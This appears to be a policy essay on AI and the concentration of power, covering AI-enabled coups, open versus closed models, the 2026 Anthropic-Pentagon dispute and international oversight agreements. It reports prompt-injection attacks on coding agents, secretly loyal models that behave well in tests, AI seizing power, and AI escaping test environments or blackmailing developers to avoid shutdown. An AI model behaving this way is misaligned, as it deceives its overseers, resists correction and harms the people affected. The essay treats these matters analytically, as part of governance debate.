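Some philosophers doubt that domination adds anything to the ordinary idea of freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and the ordinary account already explains what is wrong with one who might. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), objects that a large enough group of citizens could band together against any one of their neighbours, so by Pettit's standard everyone is dominated all the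 time.

Simpson's objection is serious if domination is all or nothing, but weaker if domination comes in degrees. Ten million strangers would find it very hard to organise against one editor, whereas a company's board could easily decide to cut her off.

Pettit's idea of domination also requires a dominator. A public that defers to twelve competing assistants doesn't have one, and neither does a society whose people lose influence without anyone planning it. Ending domination by AI companies could therefore leave people surrendering as much autonomy as before.

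### How delegation leads to control by others

Although the three risks can occur separately, delegation makes the other two more likely. Once the diner lets her assistant choose restaurants, a restaurateur has to meet the assistant's criteria rather than appeal to her directly, and whoever trains or configures the assistant decides those criteria. She has unintentionally given a company some influence over her evenings.

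The company also gains the same influence over everyone else who uses the assistant. In a hypothetical referendum, if 20 million voters asked the assistant for information and a slight change in its tone swayed one in a hundred, 200,000 votes would shift, and no voter would notice anything odd in her own conversation. Developers seem to have some power of this kind. The United Nations panel reports that further training after the initial stage can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting can add a further 27%. Raters judged between 15% and 40% of the claims from models optimised in this way likely to be misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. Persuading people is easier in an experiment than in an election, where they also hear from the other side.

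Delegating work to AI also creates openings for criminals. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in the documentation and code that popular AI coding agents read. In up to 84% of attempts, the agents ran the malicious commands, which a human programmer would probably have questioned.

A company's influence matters less if its customers can switch to alternatives, but the panel's figures suggest there are few.

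| What the panel counted | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15%, all other countries 10% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | United States 59, China 35, all other countries 13 |
| Origin of notable models in 2025 | Private sector 91% |
| Advanced lithography machines, leading-edge chip production and AI chip design | A single provider with 80% or more of the world market in each |
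| High-bandwidth memory, cloud services and access to models through programming interfaces | The three largest providers with over 60% in each |

If countries were firms, their shares of computing power would give a concentration index of at least 75² + 15² = 5,850, more than three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the American share belongs to several companies that compete fiercely, so it is better evidence of the US government's potential leverage than of any single firm's. The figures also exclude any secret clusters, and they record where machines are located rather than who uses them. A German company, for example, can rent computers in Virginia.

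The panel warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability, though it does not predict that this will happen. The conditions that could lead to these outcomes are easier to document than the outcomes themselves. AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, and private firms now make many decisions about safeguards, access and release that affect people in countries with no say over those firms. Governments that depend on foreign computing power are also exposed to what the panel calls the "coercive power" of withdrawing it. The Delphi panel raised a similar concern, rating power centralization among the most severe risks.

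### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have so far needed people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers obeyed half-heartedly, and lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the soldiers' and officers' reluctance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection such reluctance provides, even in established democracies.

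They describe three mechanisms. In the most open one, AI systems replace soldiers and officials who might have refused a head of state's orders, and he insists that the systems obey him personally, regardless of the law.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. An executive or a spy at an AI company might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve him when the time came. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a defence ministry that bought the company's products would be installing systems loyal to someone else.

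The last mechanism is exclusive access. If one AI project got far ahead, the few people who controlled its best systems might have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, weapons designers and strategists, while everyone else had only older models. The people in control could use this advantage to help a conventional military coup, to build up forces of their own, or to help an elected leader dismantle the checks on his power.

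AI could make a plot more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of refusing or talking to a journalist, and one such person is enough to stop it. The plot succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people have to take part, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real conspiracies are less fragile than this, because people are influenced by what those around them do and a single refusal rarely stops a coup, but a plotter with fewer accomplices still has fewer people to persuade.

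One weakness of the argument is that even if AI plans the occupation of a capital, people or machines must physically carry it out. An army that has automated half its work still needs people for the other half. Plotters would also face rivals, courts and loyal officers with AI systems of their own, unless the plotters' lead in AI was very large. There is good historical evidence that coups need cooperation, but it is much less clear how soon machines could supply it.

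AI systems might make coups harder. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, and they might refuse more reliably than soldiers, who can be swayed by threats to their families or hopes of promotion. Davidson and colleagues favour rules of this kind, both in the instructions that govern models and in developers' contracts with governments. However, whoever decides which orders the systems treat as unlawful gains a veto over the army.

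A commenter on LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, warns that a misaligned AI system could seize power for plotters and then keep it. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to act for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. On this view, a coup attempt would also make loss of control to AI more likely, and would mainly reduce the chance that nobody takes over.

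### Restriction and wide release

Most governments worry about fraud and biological weapons, which gives them a reason to limit who can use the most capable models. But they also worry about domination, which is a reason to make those models widely available.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restrictions to keep dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can strengthen a state and also cause mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, much as they do with uranium. AI companies would guard their models' weights against theft and build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

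The argument is strongest for harms that a single user could inflict. If each user of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of attempting a massacre with it, the chance that at least one of three users tries in a given year is 1 − 0.999³, or 0.3%. With a thousand users, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This calculation leaves out the defenders who would also have the model, and it assumes that would-be killers have been held back by the lack of such a model. But it explains why people who otherwise support open software make an exception for models that could help someone make biological weapons.

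Restricting access to AI gives more power to those who still have it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also warn that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They propose deterring states from seeking dominance through the threat that rivals would sabotage their AI projects, perhaps by hacking them or even bombing their data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

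This kind of deterrence addresses the fear of a foreign monopoly better than that of a domestic one. The threat of Chinese sabotage might stop an American project from dominating China, but it would do little to protect Americans if their own government used permitted AI systems against them. A state that tracks every advanced chip to stop smuggling can just as easily shut down a domestic critic's computers.

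The case for open models rests on the same worry about power. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. A hospital in Nairobi could adapt one to local languages and keep its patients' data on its own machines. As the United Nations panel notes, the developer cannot revoke access. In Pettit's terms, the developer has given up a capacity to interfere, which protects the hospital far better than a promise not to interfere.

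The producer has also given up its ability to interfere with the fraud ring, because the ring can remove the model's safeguards by further training and nobody can recall the weights. The panel rates the ability of open-model developers to limit misuse as "almost none". It rates the ability of closed-model developers as the highest available "but currently insufficient", so closed models have a real but limited advantage.

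Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should count only the marginal risk, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with a closed model or a search engine. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how large this risk was. The standard is a good one, but marginal risk has to be reassessed whenever models improve, because the fact that one year's model is harmless to publish is little evidence that the next year's will be.

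Open weights may also spread power less than they seem to. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West point out in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that running and developing such models still takes computing power, most of which a few large companies own. A hospital that uses an open model to avoid depending on one supplier may still have to rent servers from another.

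Wide release can also speed up delegation to AI. If a capable model is free, hundreds of insurers can automate their claims at once, and the temptation to drop human review is hardest to resist when a company has too many rivals to watch. A monopolist faces less of this pressure and can more easily keep people in charge, though it has no particular reason to.

Some critics suspect that AI companies argue for restrictions to protect their own business. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If governments licensed only companies that could afford elaborate safety programmes,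 the rules would protect established firms from new competitors and also make those firms look responsible.

The incentive exists, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving away its models at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Many people who warn of catastrophe don't sell AI, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. Looking at who would pay for a particular rule seems more useful than guessing at motives. Requiring expensive tests for every model would overwhelm small developers, whereas a duty that applies only above a very high level of spending or revenue would fall on the largest companies.

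### Proposals to escape the conflict

Several proposals are meant to limit abuse without giving control to whoever enforces the limits. One is staged access, in which a developer gives a new capability to defenders before releasing it to the public. A model that finds security flaws could go first to the operators of power grids and hospitals, so that they can repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. Somebody still has to choose which defenders get early access, and hospitals in small countries may have to wait longer for it.

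Davidson and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has sole access. Auditors would also search the models for secret loyalties. These measures would make both a coup and a theft harder to hide, but each additional body with access is another place from which the weights could leak.

The UN panel suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, money, energy and computing power, because developing advanced AI now costs too much for most states. It also mentions a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, and cheaper access to commercial models for local developers. Cheap access helps a clinic pay its bills, but the supplier can still withdraw that access, so many states want their own technology.

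Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into restricting models and more into resilience. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and that society should strengthen the defences attackers face regardless of their tools, such as banks' fraud checks and the screening of DNA orders. Where those defences work, this approach almost entirely avoids the conflict between preventing abuse and avoiding concentrated control, but it is riskier against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

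Governments could also regulate a dominant AI supplier like an electric utility, requiring it to serve all lawful customers and to give long notice before cutting anyone off. That would reduce domination without breaking up the company, provided the regulator stayed independent of it.

| Proposal | Abuse | Concentration of control | Pressure to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Gives defenders a head start | Whoever picks the defenders gains power | Delays it slightly |
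| Shared control and audits | Makes secret misuse harder | Reduces it at the top | No direct effect |
| Pooled development | Depends on the members' security | Reduces dependence on two countries | May increase it by adding competitors |
| Resilience | Limits the damage | Avoids creating gatekeepers | No direct effect |
| Duties to serve customers | Needs an exception for criminals | Leaves the monopoly but limits its discretion | No direct effect |

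The last column is the least encouraging. The five proposals concern who may use AI and who may stop them, so a society could adopt all five and its citizens could still rely on AI assistants for personal decisions, such as whom to marry.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court over who should decide what a powerful AI system may do, a question these proposals leave open.

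According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

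In autumn 2025, the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

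In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons for refusing. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he held that current AI was too unreliable for them. On surveillance, he objected that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

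DW quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The parties' stated positions on these uses were therefore nearly the same. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the disagreement as one about who decides: Anthropic wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for these purposes, and the department insisted that it, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools could safely do.

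The department's best argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. It would also be strange for a country to let each of its suppliers set conditions on its defence. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports a more practical worry from a government lawyer, that Anthropic might manipulate its software if it disliked an operation.

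On the other side, a promise to obey the law protects less when the government has a large part in deciding what the law allows. A company that declines to sell for one purpose also leaves its customer free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help the department change suppliers. The department also seems to have found the limits themselves tolerable. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement from OpenAI that its own contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The exact wording may differ in ways that mattered to the negotiators.

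When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond before acting. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the parties no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access the system after the department deployed it. Lin also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after denouncing it as a saboteur.

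A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority did not require the government to show malice and thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", while her two colleagues worried that the model was an unpredictable black box.

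The majority's reasoning is close to Pettit's, since it rests on a capacity to interfere that Anthropic had not used. But for Pettit the capacity must also be unchecked, and Anthropic's was checked by contracts, courts and a customer that could use other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the majority's principle would extend. A cloud company that threatened to suspend its service over unpaid bills could also disrupt a military operation.

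The government could also dominate AI companies. It can shut a company out of federal work and much of the business of federal contractors. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars. If the government can do this over a disagreement, other suppliers, like the newspaper editor, may learn to keep quiet without anyone threatening them, even if the Washington majority was right that Hegseth had no wish to punish speech.

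Each side had some reason to fear the other's power, and the Americans whose records were in question had reason to fear both. Their most obvious protection would be a law that binds both the companies and the department. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Such a law would not prevent people from surrendering their autonomy, since a soldier could approve targets as routinely as the benefits officials sign their files.

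The department also depended more on Claude than its threats implied. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the government required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive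 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December no decision on the request had been reported, and the designation that the Washington court upheld remained in force.

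## Human autonomy in international agreements and negotiations

The judges in the Anthropic cases relied on laws about procurement and free speech, because no American statute settles who may set limits on a military AI system. International law is even less developed. Governments have agreed on several texts that mention autonomy, agency or human control, but most are not binding, and the binding ones cover only some of the decisions that people hand to AI.

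### What the main texts protect

| Text | Operative words | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | "autonomy of individuals"; "human agency and oversight" | Not binding; 47 adherents, including the EU, at the time of the revision |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans" | Not binding; all 193 member states of the time adopted it |
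| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | "respect human dignity and individual autonomy" | Binding on states that ratify it; 21 signatories by June 2026 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"; people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" | Binding law in the EU; the ban has applied since February 2025, and most oversight duties are due in December 2027 |
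| Global Digital Compact (2024) | "ensure human oversight of technology" | Not binding; the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote |

In 2024, the OECD revised its AI Principles, replacing the 2019 phrase "capacity for human determination" with human agency and oversight. Someone can oversee a system without determining anything, so the new phrase covers more arrangements but may require less of people. The revision also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The G20, which includes countries outside the OECD, such as China, based its own 2019 principles on the OECD's.

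UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to addressing surrender of autonomy. It allows for people sometimes relying on AI because it works better, but humans must make the decision to cede control, may do so only in limited contexts, and keep ultimate responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions. The society run by AI planners would meet the first condition, since humans chose it, but not the requirement that the contexts be limited. UNESCO can't enforce any of these terms, and the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026.

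Article 7 of the Council of Europe's convention is a single sentence that obliges states to adopt or maintain measures to respect individual autonomy. The official explanatory report describes autonomy as self-determination and adds that people should have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. Article 5 protects people's ability to form opinions freely, which concerns authenticity. But each state chooses its own measures, and may either apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks they create in another way. It need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Until a signatory such as the United States ratifies, its main duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

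The AI Act is far more detailed. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* gives manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities as examples of what the EU banned on 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

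This ban best suits victims who know they have been harmed. The widower with the companion chatbot would have some difficulty using it. Even if the chatbot's tuning counted as a manipulative technique, he would have to show that he would have kept seeing his friends without that tuning, and that losing them was a significant harm.

The Global Digital Compact is the vaguest of the five texts, and its main effect has been the creation of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, an older treaty that binds more than 170 states, may protect autonomy better than any of the five. It protects privacy, freedom of thought, the right to hold opinions and participation in public affairs, and the UN panel cites all four rights in connection with AI and elections. The panel also suspects that many governance frameworks are better at responding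 to harm than at preventing it.

### What a duty of human oversight requires

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, cites health, education, justice, safety and working life as examples of the sectors covered. The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the benefits ministry would have to comply if it were in the EU.

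The ministry's supplier would have to build the system so that an official can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. The ministry would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them for such uses until December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

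The ministry could satisfy most of this on paper. Its officials are trained, the law gives them authority and their screens have a button for disagreeing. It is probably weakest on "support", because of its staffing levels. But the Act doesn't specify how many minutes an official needs for each file, as the ministry's lawyers would point out.

European data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having someone sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided on the loans. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, noting that a poor score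 led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a court might treat the ministry's recommendations as its decisions, whoever signs them.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that requiring human oversight works at all. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it can then make things worse by reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the system. This would be a demanding rule, though similar to one drug companies already face.

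The UN panel objects that nobody has turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. The law specifies who must be able to intervene, but not what share of mistakes they should catch, how quickly they should be able to undo one, or who is accountable for the mistakes they miss.

Simple measures can mislead. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and the officials in each office overrule 300.

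| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 300 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 0 | 270 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 200 | 740 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 6% |

Both offices overrule 3% of recommendations, so an inspector who counted only that would rate them equally. But oversight in Office A removes more than half of the errors, while Office B, with oversight, makes more mistakes than the 500 the system would have made alone. To detect this difference, the inspector needs somebody to work out the right answer for a sample of files without seeing the recommendation. Experienced officials are best able to do this, and the ministry has been letting them retire.

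AI agents make measurement even harder because they increasingly direct other agents. A person who reviews only the final result of a thousand automated steps can't see which steps mattered, but anyone asked to review them all will soon stop reading. The panel warns that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. It would assign people mainly to tasks that involve great uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that no machine can yet check. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, which rarely include measures of their own effect. Some include only measures of inputs, which for the ministry might be the number of officials who attended a training course.

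### Which worry came first in 2026

Politicians and officials talked about human control all year, but they often had different worries. The order in which a speaker raises surrender of control, abuse and concentration of power roughly indicates their priorities, though speechwriters also choose the order for other reasons.

The New Delhi summit in February was mainly about who would benefit from AI. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a copy circulated a few days beforehand, opens with the belief that AI's promise can be realised only if humanity shares its benefits. This belief is closest to the worry about concentration. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the final text, which is voluntary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Dozens of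 countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*, acknowledged that the commitments might lack substance but thought the most important thing was that governments were making any.

Two speakers in New Delhi did talk about people surrendering control to AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the final choice to the driver. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he wanted to make human control "a technical reality". AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports his condition that nobody should outsource responsibility to an algorithm. This is more demanding than Modi's standard, which the benefits officials would meet because they also have the final choice.

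When Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, he again put the surrender of human decisions to machines first. IANS reported that he drew three warnings from the UN panel's work. The first was about speed, and in it he said that human institutions were "not ready for machines that decide" for them. The second was about concentrated power, and the third was about the damage that persuasive falsehoods do to public debate. He described the choice as one between governing by design and "drifting by default".

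After the break-in at Hugging Face became public, loss of control was the main subject of the speeches that followed. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, which are things AI must never be allowed to do. He also complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In a statement a week later, he added that automating essential services can leave marginalised people further behind (ANI, *At a watershed moment for AI*).

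Of the social problems, concentration seems to anger Türk most. By 19 November he was saying that AI was being run in an almost medieval way, according to Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026). But he also promised, in a passage that Raja quotes, to make the relationship between AI and "our human agency" a priority for the coming years. He didn't propose a red line for it, and it is hard to see where one would go. A rule against AI that copies itself to other computers has a fairly clear boundary, but there is no comparable point at which a person has let an assistant make too many everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner.

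In September 2025, scientists and former politicians issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert and asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

At the General Assembly in September 2026, Guterres changed the order of his points. ITWeb reports that he began with power, which he said was "highly-concentrated" and now depended on data, computing capacity and algorithms. He then called for a responsible pace of development and independent oversight. Near the end, he made a narrow point about surrender, saying that people must never surrender life-and-death decisions to machines.

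### The declaration of 21 September

The day before that speech, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal. Several newspapers credited it to 22 countries, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, of whom two are Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission. They represent 20 countries and the Commission:

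- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Other European countries:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability levels.

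The examples in the appeal all involve AI systems that evade safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and get into other people's computers, although "direction" could also cover a society that has stopped directing itself. None of the three requests would affect the benefits ministry, whose system might pass every safety test. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, likewise gave cross-border risks as his reason for joining, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

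The appeal is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting or what the states would do there. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb preferred the same model but was willing to put the institution outside the UN if that would attract countries that distrust the UN.

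In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticizes politicians for worrying about losing control over the technology when people are losing control over the companies behind it. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. Enforcing existing laws would be quicker and would probably deter careless testing. It would do less to stop people from voluntarily giving up control, because customers who delegate too much have usually broken no law, and neither has the company they delegate to.

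On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a further declaration initiated by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. It puts misuse first, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by the risks from "growing autonomy", which refers to the autonomy of AI systems rather than of people.

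The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

### What governments say about global rules

The United States objects most openly to global rules on AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. He favoured relying on free citizens and sovereign nations instead of bureaucratic management. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. President Trump told the Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence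 wins", though he also promised to monitor the risks.

Kratsios's argument is itself about autonomy. If an international body controlled AI, a government that censors its own people could get a say in what AI assistants in other countries may discuss, and citizens would have no practical way to vote the body out. This is a good reason to keep such a body's powers narrow, but a weaker reason to oppose inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models, because inspections limit very few citizens' choices.

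The American government does accept voluntary commitments. It did not sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, which had 64 signatories including China (HRD, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*), but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In September 2026, six large companies signed a White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement. About 400 scientists from 34 countries replied in October that voluntary promises were not enough, and called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

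China supports global governance in principle, preferably through the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. That year its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that mankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" (quoted in CeSIA's *National Governance*). In the initiative, China also insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' social systems. It therefore wants AI to be under human control, with each government deciding who exercises that control. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and appears in the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, but it did not join the Nordic-led appeal. Chinese and American officials pledged further bilateral talks on AI safety on 20 September.

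The EU has its own binding law and wants others to adopt compatible standards. Von der Leyen signed the September appeal, but in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue systems. The two positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant risks within the EU. However, an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach a hospital in Ghent before any European official knew about it.

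Governments of developing countries often complain of exclusion, though they do not form a single bloc. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance that is centred on the United Nations, accords with national laws and helps poorer countries build their own capacity. They object less to global rules than to a few rich countries writing them. The September appeal includes a promise not to widen the gap in access, which partly addresses their concerns.

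Some experts agree that the UN is the right place, and *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), which Norway funded, argues that it must lead. But a body where every country has a seat moves slowly, and Støre himself thought the G7 and G20 had a more concentrated approach. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, welcomed technical cooperation in November while stressing that states could supervise models in different ways.

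### Technological sovereignty

The EU calls its independence from foreign suppliers "strategic autonomy", and other governments speak of technological or digital sovereignty. The UN panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

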